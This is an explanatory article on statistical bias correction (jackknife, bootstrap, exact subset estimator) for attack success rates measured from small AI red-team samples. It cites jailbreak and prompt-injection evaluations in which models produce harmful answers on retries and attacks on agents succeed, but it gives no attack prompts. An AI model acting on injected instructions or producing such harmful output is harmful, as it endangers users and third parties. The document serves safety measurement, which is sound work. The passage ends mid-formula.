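# Jackknife and bootstrap bias correction for failure rates estimated from small AI red-team samples

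## What a red-team failure rate measures, and when its estimate is biased

The jackknife and the bootstrap are statistical methods for judging the error of an estimate from the same sample that produced it. The jackknife recomputes the estimate with part of the sample left out. The bootstrap recomputes it on new samples drawn with replacement from the observed data. Statisticians use both to set margins of error and to correct bias, which means working out how far an estimate tends to err in one direction and subtracting that amount. Both methods suit red teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking an AI model to see whether it will produce harmful output, because red teams often estimate how frequently a model fails from a few dozen attempts. Only some of the numbers they report are systematically too low or too high, so the rest need no bias correction.

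A red-team test starts from a set of requests, each a harmful task or question, such as asking for help building a phishing website. A human or automated attacker turns the request into a prompt, the model responds, and a judge, either a person or another model, labels the response harmful or harmless. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats one pass through this pipeline as one attempt. An attempt is a failure if the judge labels the response harmful. Papers on attacks call the same event a success, which is why the term "attack success rate" is common.

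The count of failures describes only the attempts the team made, which is rarely what anyone wants to know. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, using the distinction from inferential statistics between an estimate and an estimand. The observed failure rate is an estimate, and the estimand is the underlying probability of failure. When a developer says that a new model is safer than the old one, the claim is about the two models' probabilities of failure, and the observed rates matter only as far as they estimate those probabilities well.

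### Two failures in twenty attempts

Suppose a team sends one request to a model 20 times, each time in a fresh conversation with the same settings, and the judge finds 2 failures. Write n for the number of attempts and c for the number of failures. The observed rate c/n is 2/20, or 0.10. (This case is an illustration, as are the calculations on it below; the numbers do not come from a test of a real model.)

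The failure rate, p, is the probability that one attempt ends in a failure. It can't be observed directly. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next, and 20 attempts are only a sample of what the model would do. Estimating p from c/n requires an assumption about how the attempts relate to one another. The usual assumption is that they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every attempt has the same p and the result of one has no effect on any other. Feng and colleagues assume this for repeated attempts on a single request, but let p differ from one request to the next. The assumption is reasonable when a team keeps resending one prompt, but poor when an attacker reads each refusal before deciding what to try next.

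Bias is a property of a procedure, so it takes many imagined tests to define it. Let the true p be 0.1, and imagine that the team runs its test of 20 attempts over and over. Under the i.i.d. assumption c follows a binomial distribution. About 12% of the tests turn up no failure, 27% turn up one, 29% two, 19% three, and 13% four or more. Each test yields an estimate, and three numbers summarise how good the estimates are:

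- The bias is the average of the estimates over all these tests, minus the true value.
- The variance is the average squared distance between the estimates and their own average. Its square root, the standard deviation, is on the same scale as the estimate.
- The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimates and the true value. It equals the variance plus the square of the bias.

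The estimate c/n has zero bias. If each attempt scores 1 when it ends in a failure and 0 when it does not, each score has average p, so the sum of n scores has average np, and dividing by n gives p. This proof assumes that the team chose n in advance and that each attempt has probability p of ending in a failure, but the attempts need not be independent. If the team spreads its attempts evenly over requests with different failure rates, c/n is an unbiased estimate of the average of those rates, by the same reasoning.

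So an ordinary failure rate needs no bias correction, however small the sample, but it is still noisy. The variance of c/n is p(1 − p)/n. At p = 0.1 and n = 20, the variance is 0.0045 and the standard deviation is 0.067, so a team whose model fails 10% of the time will quite often report 5% or 15%. Reducing this noise requires more attempts, since reanalyzing the same 20 results can't do it.

This result assumes that n is fixed in advance and that the judge labels outputs correctly. If a team stops testing at its first failure, n is not fixed in advance, and c/n can be badly biased. If the judge mislabels some outputs, c/n is an unbiased estimate of how often the judge labels outputs harmful, which may differ considerably from how often they are harmful.

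### Why retries matter

Most published attack success rates are not c/n. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a common version counts a request as broken if any of several responses to it is harmful, then reports the fraction of requests broken, not the fraction of responses that are harmful. This estimates the attack success rate at k (ASR@k), the probability that at least one of k attempts on a request ends in a failure.

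For i.i.d. attempts on one request the formula is short, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive it on the way to a study of how success grows with repeated sampling. One attempt passes without a failure with probability 1 − p. All k attempts do so with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

ASR@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt fails independently with probability p, the probability of at least one failure in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which equals p when k = 1. At p = 0.1 and k = 10, it is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 0.651, so a model that refuses 90% of the time is still more likely than not to fail at least once in ten attempts.

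ASR@k is worth reporting because an attacker can automate retries, and for many purposes one harmful answer is enough. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a failure rate of 1% per attempt gives about a 60% chance of at least one failure over 90 attempts. They also tested the effect of repeated sampling without any attack, by sending 50 plainly worded harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small open model, 100 times each at an ordinary sampling setting. A judge built on the model Qwen3 had found no failures with one response per request, but with 100 responses it found at least one failure on half of the requests. An informal reading of the outputs by hand put the share nearer 42%, so the judge probably overcounted failures somewhat, but judge error alone can't easily explain the increase from zero.

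Developers now report failure rates both per attempt and over repeated attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads while working. On one benchmark, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success with one attempt, 0.7% with ten, and 1.0% with fifteen. In a harsher test, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded on 9.26% of the attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. Under the safeguards in force, an older model answered most of those requests. Both figures describe the same 8,000 attempts, but a reader who saw only the 9.26% would think the model usually resists attack, and a reader who saw only the 31 of 40 would think it usually fails.

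ASR@k rises with k, so a figure reported without its k is nearly meaningless. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison by Huang and colleagues (2023), who reported a rate of 0.89 for their own attack, which varies a model's sampling settings, and 0.31 for an established rival. The first figure came from the best of 392 responses per request and the second from a single response. If a request has a failure rate of at least 1% per response, 392 attempts yield at least one failure with probability 0.98 or higher, regardless of the attack's merits.

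Whether the at-least-one rule is appropriate depends on the threat. An appendix to *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes it as the right measure for an attacker satisfied with any success. The appendix also develops a stricter rule, under which an attack counts only if all k attempts succeed. For a single request, the probability of this is p^k, which matters to someone who wants to know whether an attack is reliable.

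### Why the plug-in estimate of ASR@k is too low

The team with 2 failures in 20 attempts does not know p, but it can use c/n = 0.10 in the formula instead. The result is called a plug-in estimate. For ASR@10, it is 1 − (1 − 0.10)^10, or 0.651.

If the true p is 0.1, the estimate happens to be exactly right, but the procedure is still biased, as we can see by considering all possible tests.

| Failures in 20 attempts | Observed rate c/n | Share of tests, if p = 0.1 | Plug-in estimate of ASR@10 |
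|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 12.2% | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 27.0% | 0.401 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 28.5% | 0.651 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 19.0% | 0.803 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 9.0% | 0.893 |
| 5 or more | 0.25 or more | 4.3% | 0.944 or more |

In the rows for one failure and three failures, the observed rates of 0.05 and 0.15 are equally far below and above the true rate, so their errors cancel in c/n. They do not cancel in ASR@10, where the low result gives an estimate 0.250 below the true value and the high result gives one only 0.152 above it. ASR@k climbs steeply when p is near zero and flattens as p approaches 1, so underestimating p changes ASR@k more than overestimating it by the same amount. Weighting every possible result by its probability gives an average plug-in estimate of 0.568. The true value is 0.651, so the bias is −0.083.

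This is a case of Jensen's inequality. If a function is concave, meaning it bends downward, its average value is at most its value at the average input, and strictly less when the input varies over a stretch where the function curves. For a straight line the two are equal, which is why c/n is unbiased. ASR@k is concave in p for every k of 2 or more, so its plug-in estimate is too low on average for every p strictly between 0 and 1 and every finite n. This is a problem for safety work because the bias makes models look more robust to retries than they are.

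The size of the bias comes from a textbook approximation, applied here to red-team data. Write g(p) for 1 − (1 − p)^k and expand it around the true p:

g(c/n) ≈ g(p) + g′(p)·(c/n − p) + ½·g″(p)·(c/n − p)².

Now average over all possible tests. The middle term vanishes, because c/n is unbiased. In the last term the average of (c/n − p)² is the variance of c/n, which is p(1 − p)/n. That leaves a bias of about ½·g″(p)·p(1 − p)/n. The second derivative g″(p), which measures how sharply the curve bends, is −k(k − 1)(1 − p)^(k−2). Substituting it gives

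bias ≈ −k(k − 1)·p·(1 − p)^(k−1) / (2n).

With p = 0.1, n = 20 and k = 10, the formula gives −0.087, while the exact value is −0.083. The difference comes from the omitted terms of the expansion, which shrink faster than 1/n as the sample grows.

At k = 1 the formula correctly gives zero bias. The bias first grows with k, then fades as ASR@k approaches 1 and its curve flattens. For small p, the bias is largest near k = 2/p. In the running case that is k = 20, where the true value is 0.878 and the plug-in estimate averages 0.738, a shortfall of 0.140. The size of the bias at this worst point is roughly 0.27 divided by np, the expected number of failures, so it is serious when two failures are expected but small when twenty are.

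Doubling n halves the bias, so at k = 10 and p = 0.1 a team needs about 50 attempts on the request to reduce it to −0.035. Researchers who test code-writing models met the same problem earlier, because they report the chance that at least one of k generated programs works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that the plug-in estimate is considerably too low, and that it is still too low even when n is more than five times k. A model can therefore seem to improve merely because researchers sampled it more. The same paper proves that a different formula, the exact subset estimator, has no bias when n is at least k.

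For a single request, bias contributes less to the plug-in estimate's error than variance does. In the running example, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.274, and squared bias makes up only about 8% of its mean squared error. Bias matters more when estimates are averaged over many requests, because the noise partly cancels but the bias, which has the same sign for every request, does not.

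### Other quantities with the same problem

Any reported number that is a curved function of an observed rate has this kind of bias, and we can predict its sign and rough size with the same expansion.

The all-attempts-succeed measure in *The Great Pretender* curves in the opposite direction, so its plug-in estimate is too high. For k = 2, the average of (c/n)² is exactly p² plus the variance of c/n. In the running case, this sum is 0.01 + 0.0045, so the estimate is 45% too high on average and makes an attack look more dependable than it is.

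Log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), appear whenever an analyst fits a logistic regression to failures. At p = 0.1 the true log odds are −2.20, and the expansion predicts that an estimate from 20 attempts has a bias of about −0.22. Strictly speaking, the average estimate does not exist, because 12% of 20-attempt tests contain no failures and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

A ratio of two failure rates, such as "the new model fails half as often as the old one", is a curved function of the rate in the denominator. A failure rate adjusted for the judge's mistakes is also curved if the team had to estimate the judge's error rates, because those estimates are in its denominator. The difference between two failure rates is linear, so its estimate is unbiased under the same conditions as c/n. This is a modest reason to report differences when a difference answers the question.

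### When the order of two attacks depends on k

ASR@k also matters because it can rank attacks differently from the failure rate. Feng and colleagues compared two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini using HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The ADV-LLM attack did better on a single attempt, but by 15 attempts it had fallen behind an attack that makes random changes to the text of the request. Nguyen and colleagues saw a larger reversal between two attacks on the open model Vicuna. An attack that rewrites the request had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for one that wraps it in a fictional story. When both were limited to five responses per request, the rates were 16% and 66% respectively. The second comparison also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the reversal cannot be attributed entirely to the number of attempts.

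Figures published by Anthropic rank two models differently depending on whether failures are counted by attempt or by scenario. In computer-use tasks where the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario, 2.50% of attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5 and 3.57% against Claude Opus 5 with its extended reasoning turned off. But at least one attempt succeeded in 6 of 14 scenarios for Fable 5, compared with 4 of 14 for Opus 5. A difference of two scenarios could easily be luck, so these figures show that the two measures can disagree, but they are weak evidence about which model is safer.

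How much retries raise an attack's average success rate depends on how failures are spread over requests. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an invented programming example that also applies to attacks. Suppose one attack has failure rates of 0.001, 0.7 and 0.9 on three requests, and another has 0.05, 0.1 and 0.25. On a single attempt, the first averages 53% and the second 13%. With retries, the first attack's average ASR@k soon levels off near two thirds, because two of its requests fail within a few attempts and the third hardly ever does. The second attack's average keeps rising. The paper says the second overtakes the first at roughly k = 20, but direct calculation from the stated rates gives k = 11, where the averages are 0.67 for the first and 0.69 for the second.

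A team that relied on plug-in estimates would probably miss that crossing. With 20 attempts on each request, the plug-in average at k = 11 is still 0.67 for the first attack, because its rates are in a range where the bias is tiny, and 0.62 for the second. The estimates therefore rank the wrong attack higher, and the second attack's average does not overtake the first's until k = 15.

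## Computing the three corrections

The bias of a plug-in estimate depends on the unknown p, so the team has to estimate the bias from the same test results. The jackknife does this by comparing estimates from samples of different sizes. The bootstrap does it by calculating how far off the estimate would be, on average, in repeated tests of an imaginary model whose failure rate is exactly c/n. The calculations below illustrate both methods on ASR@10 for the team with 2 failures in 20 attempts, and don't come from the statistical papers.

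The symbol θ̂ ("theta-hat") denotes the estimate from all n attempts. Here it is the plug-in estimate of ASR@10, 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65132. The extra decimals matter because the leave-one-out jackknife multiplies a small difference by 19.

### The leave-one-out jackknife

Maurice Quenouille introduced the jackknife in 1949 to estimate bias, and John Tukey extended it to standard errors in 1958, as Efron and Gong (1983) recount in *A Leisurely Look at the Bootstrap, the Jackknife, and Cross-Validation*. According to Chambers (2011), in *Jackknife Estimation of Stationary Autoregressive Models*, Tukey chose the name with a boy scout's knife in mind, a crude tool that will do in any emergency.

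The method assumes that the bias is roughly a/n, where a is an unknown constant. The bias of ASR@k has this form, since its approximate formula has n in the denominator and nothing else in it depends on n. Smaller samples are therefore more biased, and the gap between a full-sample estimate and a smaller-sample one contains information about a. The steps are:

1. Compute θ̂ from all n attempts.
2. Leave out the first attempt and compute the same estimate from the remaining n − 1. Put it back, leave out the second, and continue until every attempt has had its turn.
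3. Average these n estimates. Call the average L.
4. Estimate the bias as (n − 1)(L − θ̂).
5. Subtract the estimated bias from θ̂, which gives nθ̂ − (n − 1)L.

The multiplier in step 4 follows from the assumption that a sample of n attempts has bias a/n. A sample of n − 1 attempts then has bias a/(n − 1), which differs from a/n by a/(n(n − 1)). Multiplying that difference by n − 1 gives a/n.

For the team's data there are only two calculations to do in step 2, because every attempt was either a failure or not. Leaving out one of the 2 failures leaves 1 failure in 19 attempts, and the estimate is 1 − (18/19)^10 = 0.41764. Leaving out one of the 18 harmless attempts leaves 2 failures in 19, and the estimate is 1 − (17/19)^10 = 0.67118. Then:

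L = (2 × 0.41764 + 18 × 0.67118) / 20 = 0.64583

estimated bias = 19 × (0.64583 − 0.65132) = −0.104

corrected estimate = 0.651 + 0.104 = 0.756 (from unrounded figures).

### The split-sample jackknife

The split-sample version compares the estimate from the full sample with the estimates from its two halves. It is the older form. Quenouille used it in his 1949 paper on time series, where he cut the series in two. Dhaene and Jochmans developed a modern version in *Split-Panel Jackknife Estimation of Fixed-Effect Models* for panel data, which follow the same people or firms over several periods. They use blocks of consecutive observations because each observation may depend on earlier ones, and deleting single observations would break up that dependence.

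1. Compute θ̂ from all n attempts.
2. Divide the attempts into two halves by a rule chosen before anyone looks at the results, such as odd-numbered and even-numbered attempts.
3. Compute the estimate separately in each half and average the two. Call the average H.
4. Estimate the bias as H − θ̂.
5. Subtract it from θ̂, which gives 2θ̂ − H.

Step 4 has no multiplier because the bias of a half-sample estimate is a/(n/2), or 2a/n, which differs from the full-sample bias by the a/n that needs removing. Chambers gives one formula for both versions of the jackknife. If each smaller sample contains m of the n attempts, the corrected estimate is n/(n − m) times θ̂, minus m/(n − m) times the average of the smaller-sample estimates. Setting m to n − 1 gives the leave-one-out jackknife, and setting it to n/2 gives the split-sample one.

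The team's corrected estimate now depends on which halves the two failures fall in. If each half of 10 attempts contains one failure, both halves have a rate of 0.1 and an estimate of 0.651. H then equals θ̂, so the estimated bias is zero and the corrected estimate stays at 0.651. If one half contains both failures, its estimate is 1 − 0.8^10 = 0.893 and the other half's is 0. Then H = 0.446, the estimated bias is −0.205, and the corrected estimate is 2 × 0.651 − 0.446 = 0.856. Relying on a single random split adds variance because both failures land in the same half with probability 9/19, which makes the team almost as likely to report 0.856 as 0.651.

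An odd number of attempts can't be halved evenly. Chambers derives weights for unequal subsamples, but the formula printed in the 2011 working paper has the wrong sign on the second weight, which can be checked by setting the two subsample lengths equal. A simpler remedy is to weight each half's estimate by its share of the attempts when computing H. The weighted biases still add up to 2a/n, so 2θ̂ − H still removes the leading term.

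Dividing the sample further can remove more of the bias. In another of Chambers's results, three times θ̂, minus three times the average from halves, plus the average from thirds, also eliminates the 1/n² term. This is unattractive with 20 or 30 attempts because the thirds would often contain no failures and the larger weights would magnify the noise.

### The bootstrap

Bradley Efron introduced the bootstrap thirty years after Quenouille's first paper, in an article subtitled "Another Look at the Jackknife". As Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, sets it out, the method puts equal probability on each observed result and treats that distribution as if it were the true one. For bias correction it works like this:

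1. Compute θ̂ from all n attempts.
2. Draw n results at random from the n observed results, with replacement, so that some attempts turn up more than once and others not at all.
3. Compute the estimate from the redrawn sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times and average the estimates. Call the average M.
5. Estimate the bias as M − θ̂ and subtract it, which gives 2θ̂ − M.

If c/n were the true failure rate, θ̂ would be the true value of ASR@k, and M − θ̂ would be the exact bias of the plug-in estimate. The method assumes that the actual bias is about the same.

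Efron points out that M can sometimes be calculated exactly, without random draws, and this is possible for a single request. Each redrawn result is a failure with probability c/n, so the number of failures in a redrawn sample follows a binomial distribution. With c/n = 0.1 and n = 20, this is the same distribution that gave an average plug-in estimate of 0.568 for a model with p = 0.1. So M = 0.568, the estimated bias is 0.568 − 0.651 = −0.083, and the corrected estimate is 0.735.

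Efron and Gong show that the leave-one-out jackknife estimate of bias is n/(n − 1) times the bootstrap estimate when the bootstrap is applied to a quadratic approximation of the estimator. ASR@2 is quadratic in p, so for it the relation is exact. In the running case, the bootstrap adds 0.0045 to the plug-in estimate and the jackknife adds 20/19 of that. ASR@10 is not quadratic in p, and the two corrections differ by more than a factor of 20/19.

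The analytical correction needs no resampling. It substitutes c/n for p in the approximate bias formula for ASR@k, which gives an estimated bias of −0.087 for the team's data and a corrected estimate of 0.738. It works well for ASR@k because the second derivative is easy to write down, but a more complicated statistic would require a new formula.

### A plain failure rate stays the same

None of the three methods alters c/n, which is what one would hope, because c/n has no bias to remove.

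For the leave-one-out jackknife, leaving out one of the c failures gives a rate of (c − 1)/(n − 1), and leaving out one of the n − c other attempts gives c/(n − 1). The n rates add up to

[c(c − 1) + (n − c)c] / (n − 1) = c(n − 1) / (n − 1) = c.

Their average is therefore c/n. L equals θ̂ and the estimated bias is zero.

For the split-sample jackknife, suppose the halves contain c₁ and c₂ failures. Their rates are 2c₁/n and 2c₂/n, which average to (c₁ + c₂)/n, or c/n again, however unevenly the failures are divided between the halves.

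For the bootstrap, each redrawn result is a failure with probability c/n, so the average redrawn rate is also c/n. Efron uses this as the simplest example of the method. With 1,000 redrawn samples of the team's data, the simulated average typically differs from 0.10 by about 0.002. Any change that a bootstrap correction makes to the plain failure rate is therefore simulation error, and treating it as bias would only add noise.

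The same algebra applies to any fixed weighted sum of failure rates, including the difference between two models' rates, as long as each model's attempts are resampled separately.

### The exact subset estimator

For ASR@k there is a better option than any of these corrections. The exact subset estimator is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. It is the share of all possible groups of k attempts, taken from the n that the team made, that contain at least one failure. OpenAI's 2021 paper on code-writing models popularised it, and Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, give a short proof that it is unbiased, which goes as follows.

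Because the attempts are i.i.d., any group of k attempts chosen without looking at the results contains at least one failure with probability ASR@k. If the group scores 1 when it contains a failure and 0 when it does not, the score is an unbiased but very crude estimate of ASR@k. Averaging the scores of all possible groups of k attempts keeps the estimate unbiased, even though the groups overlap. There are C(n, k) groups, and C(n − c, k) of them contain no failure, because all their members come from the n − c harmless attempts. The average score is therefore 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), which is the formula above.

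For the team's data, C(20, 10) is 184,756 and C(18, 10) is 43,758, so the estimate is 1 − 0.237 = 0.763. One can also get the 0.237 without large numbers, because a group of 10 avoids both failures only if both are among the 10 attempts it leaves out, which has probability (10/20) × (9/19). With c failures, the product has c factors, starting at (n − k)/n and subtracting 1 from the top and bottom each time. Software should use this product because the binomial coefficients become enormous when n is in the hundreds. If fewer than k attempts were harmless, every group contains a failure and the estimate is 1.

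The next table shows the estimates of ASR@10 for one to six failures in 20 attempts. The last row shows the average estimates over all possible tests of a model with p = 0.1, for which the true ASR@10 is 0.651.

| Failures in 20 attempts | Plug-in | Bootstrap | Leave-one-out | Exact subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.401 | 0.466 | 0.487 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.651 | 0.735 | 0.756 | 0.763 |
| 3 | 0.803 | 0.882 | 0.896 | 0.895 |
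| 4 | 0.893 | 0.957 | 0.964 | 0.957 |
| 5 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.984 |
| 6 | 0.972 | 1.005 | 1.003 | 0.995 |
| Average if p = 0.1 | 0.568 | 0.632 | 0.647 | 0.651 |

If p is 0.1, the corrections in the row for two failures move the estimate away from the true value. Bias, however, depends on the average over all tests, which is in the last row. The exact subset estimator removes all of the bias. In this example, the leave-one-out jackknife removes about 95% of it and the bootstrap about 77%. The split-sample jackknife's estimate in any one test depends on the split, but it averages 0.642, so it removes about 89% of the bias.

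For ASR@k on a request with at least k i.i.d. attempts, resampling is unnecessary as a bias correction because the exact formula is unbiased and easier to compute. At k = 2, the leave-one-out jackknife gives the same answer as the formula, because the plug-in estimate's bias is then purely of the form a/n. At higher k, the jackknife only approximates the formula's result.

The subset argument extends to other measures. If an attack counts only when all k attempts succeed, the unbiased estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k). With 2 failures in 20 and k = 2, this is 1/190, or 0.0053, about half the plug-in estimate of 0.01. Walder and Karkhanis, who study training models on the best of several answers, also derive a version for graded scores. A red team that rates harm on a scale could use it to estimate the average worst score in k attempts. The estimate is a weighted sum of the n scores. When they are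 sorted from lowest to highest, the score in position i has weight C(i − 1, k − 1)/C(n, k), the share of groups of k scores in which it is the highest. If five responses score 0, 0, 1, 2 and 5, and k = 2, the weights are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the estimated worst score in two attempts is 0.2 + 0.6 + 2.0 = 2.8.

### When a correction is worth making

Removing bias usually increases variance somewhat. Chambers quotes a textbook warning that a jackknife estimate can have a larger or smaller mean squared error than the original, depending on the population. Efron called bias correction "an almost fruitless chore" in one case, where he estimated the error rate of a classification rule from two groups of ten observations. The bias was about 0.06, but the error varied from sample to sample with a standard deviation of 0.14.

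For a single red-team request in the running example, the plug-in estimate has a mean squared error of 0.082 and the exact subset estimator, which is unbiased, has 0.086, so the unbiased estimate is slightly worse on this measure. When a team averages over just two requests at p = 0.1, the unbiased estimate already has the lower mean squared error, and with fifty its error is about a fifth of the plug-in's. Most published attack success rates are averages over dozens or hundreds of requests, so the unbiased estimate is the better default.

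### Which quantities still need resampling

An exact formula exists only for quantities that are polynomials in p of degree n or less. The probability of seeing c failures in n attempts is a polynomial in p of degree n, so the average of any estimate computed from c is a polynomial of degree n or less. For the estimate to be unbiased, that average must equal the quantity being estimated. ASR@k meets this condition when k is at most n. When k exceeds n, no unbiased estimator exists, as Walder and Karkhanis also prove. The condition also rules out log odds, the ratio of two failure rates, and the number of retries an attacker needs for an even chance of success.

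Unbiased estimates can also give biased results after further processing. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a common way to forecast attacks with large numbers of retries, in which researchers estimate ASR@k at several values of k, average over requests, take logarithms and fit a power law. Even if every ASR@k estimate is unbiased, the fitted exponent is generally biased because the logarithm is nonlinear. There is no simple formula for this bias, so correcting it would require recomputing the whole fit on reduced or redrawn samples.

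Suppose a model fails on 8 of 40 attempts, so the estimated log odds of failure are ln(8/32) = −1.386. For the jackknife correction, leaving out a failure gives ln(7/32) = −1.520, and leaving out a harmless attempt gives ln(8/31) = −1.355. Averaged over all 40 attempts, the leave-one-out estimates come to −1.3876, which is 0.0013 below the full estimate. Multiplying this difference by n − 1 = 39 gives an estimated bias of −0.051, and subtracting the bias gives corrected log odds of −1.335.

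The bootstrap works less well on this example because about one redrawn sample in 7,500 contains no failures. The log odds for such a sample are infinite, which leaves the bootstrap average undefined. Most runs of 1,000 draws will include no such sample and will produce a plausible correction, but about one run in eight will include at least one and fail to produce a finite correction. Discarding the infinite values without reporting it would hide the problem. It is better to use the jackknife here or choose a statistic that stays finite, such as log odds computed after adding half a failure and half a non-failure to the counts.

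### Bootstrap draws and impossible values

The number of bootstrap draws matters only when the average M has to be simulated. The simulation error in the estimated bias is the standard deviation of the redrawn estimates divided by the square root of the number of draws. For ASR@10 with 2 failures in 20 attempts, that standard deviation is 0.274 and the bias is −0.083. With 100 draws the error is about 0.027, about a third of the bias. It falls to 0.009 with 1,000 draws and 0.003 with 10,000.

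Estimating bias takes more draws than estimating a standard error, because bias is a small difference between two larger numbers. Older advice to use fewer draws mostly concerns standard errors. In a test by Efron and Gong, 512 draws gave only slightly better standard errors than 128, and an unlimited number would have improved them very little more. Computer time was also a real expense in 1979, when Efron reported that 100 draws in a problem with 40 observations cost about 40 cents at Stanford. Now 10,000 draws on a table of judged results take almost no time and need no further queries to the model, since they reuse labels the team already has.

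Hahn, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Correction for Cross-section and Panel Data*, prove that for a broad class of efficient estimators, the leave-one-out jackknife and the bootstrap have nearly the same variance when the data are i.i.d. A team can therefore choose between them on convenience. The jackknife uses no random numbers, so two analysts with the same data get the same answer.

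Corrected estimates can also fall outside the range of possible values. With 6 failures in 20 attempts, the bootstrap puts ASR@10 at 1.005 and the leave-one-out jackknife puts it at 1.003. The split-sample jackknife can overshoot much further, giving 1.120 when there are 3 failures in 20 attempts and all 3 land in the same half. The exact subset estimator always lies between 0 and 1 because it is the share of 10-attempt groups that contain at least one failure.

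If a corrected value above 1 is the final figure for one request, a team can report it as 1 and note the change. If the value will be averaged with those for other requests, the team should keep it unchanged. Reducing every value above 1 to 1 without adjusting the low values lowers the average and restores some of the bias that the correction removed. Correcting the log odds and converting back to a probability would keep every value in range, but the result would still be biased, because an unbiased estimate of the log odds does not convert to an unbiased estimate of the probability.

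## Why a single split inflates the variance

For the team with 2 failures in 20 attempts, the split-sample jackknife estimates ASR@10 as either 0.651 or 0.856, depending on how the two failures fall between the halves. Hahn and colleagues show that a larger sample only partly fixes this. The corrected estimate gets closer to the truth as the sample grows, but the bias estimate it uses remains just as variable relative to the bias itself. This adds variance that the leave-one-out jackknife and the bootstrap avoid.

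Their paper is about econometric estimators in general and does not discuss red teaming. The ASR@k calculations below apply its reasoning to i.i.d. attempts on a single request.

### The expansion of an estimator

The argument begins by writing an estimator's error as a sum of terms that shrink at different speeds. ASR@2 is the simplest example. Let q = 1 − p be the safe rate, the probability that an attempt does not end in a failure. ASR@2 is 1 − q², so estimating it amounts to estimating q². Let q̂ be the observed safe rate, 1 − c/n, and let e be its error, q̂ − q. The plug-in estimate of q² is then

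q̂² = (q + e)² = q² + 2qe + e².

The term 2qe averages zero over repeated tests because q̂ is unbiased. The term e² is never negative, and its average is the variance of q̂, pq/n, which accounts for all of the bias. At p = 0.1 and n = 20, e² averages only 0.0045, while 2qe has a standard deviation of about 0.12, so almost all of the error in any one test comes from 2qe.

Most estimators are not exact squares, but many have an expansion of the same kind. Hahn and colleagues write it as

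√n(θ̂ − θ) = A₁ + A₂/√n + A₃/n + smaller terms,

where θ is the true value. A₁ is √n times an average of independent contributions, one from each observation, each with mean zero. A₂ consists of products of two such averages and A₃ of products of three. The powers of n in front of them are there so that the A's themselves neither grow nor shrink as the sample gets larger. For q̂², A₁ is 2q√n·e, A₂ is ne², and A₃ is zero.

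The bias of θ̂ is approximately the average of A₂ divided by n. The variance of the three terms together is approximately Var(A₁) + v/n, with

v = Var(A₂) + 2√n·E[A₁A₂] + 2E[A₁A₃],

where E denotes an average over repeated tests. Var(A₁) is the first-order variance, which is all that a textbook margin of error takes into account, and v is the higher-order variance. Because the expansion multiplies the error by √n, both have to be divided by n to get back to the variance of the estimate itself. The first-order part then shrinks like 1/n and the higher-order part like 1/n².

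### Bias estimates that behave like averages

Each correction subtracts â/n, where â is its estimate of the constant a in the approximate bias a/n. This amount is small compared with the leading noise, so none of the corrections changes A₁. They all have the same first-order variance, and their variances can differ only in higher-order terms.

Whether it does depends on how â behaves in large samples. An estimate is asymptotically linear if its error is an average of independent mean-zero contributions from the individual observations, plus a negligible remainder. Its error then shrinks like 1/√n. For q̂² the constant a is pq, and the leave-one-out jackknife estimates it by n/(n − 1) times the product of the observed failure and safe rates, which approaches pq as those rates approach p and q.

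Hahn and colleagues' first theorem covers efficient estimators, which have the lowest first-order variance that a well-behaved estimator can have under the model's assumptions. If θ̂ is efficient, correcting it with any asymptotically linear bias estimate â gives the same higher-order variance, so a more sophisticated formula for the bias does not reduce that variance.

They explain that an asymptotically linear â affects the higher-order variance only through its covariance with θ̂. Any two asymptotically linear estimates of a are estimating the same constant, so their difference is an estimate of zero. If that difference were correlated with θ̂, adding a suitable multiple of it to θ̂ would cancel some of the noise and lower the first-order variance. But θ̂ is efficient, so this is impossible. The difference must therefore be uncorrelated with θ̂, which means both estimates of a have the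 same covariance with θ̂. The reasoning extends a 1978 result by the econometrician Jerry Hausman.

A second theorem shows that the leave-one-out jackknife, the bootstrap and the usual analytical correction all give asymptotically linear estimates of a if the terms of the expansion are products of averages. Maximum likelihood estimators have expansions of this form under standard conditions. For them, the expansions of the leave-one-out jackknife and the bootstrap also match through the third term.

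The first theorem is almost trivial for harmful-or-harmless labels on a single request. The model has one unknown, p, and does not otherwise restrict the data. Hahn and colleagues point out that in an unrestricted model, all asymptotically linear estimates of a are equivalent in large samples.

### Why the split-sample bias estimate never settles down

The split-sample jackknife's estimate of the bias is not asymptotically linear. Hahn and colleagues show why with normally distributed data that have an unknown mean and a variance of 1, where θ is the square of the mean. The obvious estimate of θ, the square of the sample mean, has a bias of exactly 1/n, so a = 1.

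The leave-one-out estimate of a turns out to be the ordinary sample variance. It has a standard deviation of 0.32 with 20 observations and 0.03 with 2,000, so it settles down on the true value. The split-sample estimate is

â = ½(ξ₁ − ξ₂)²,

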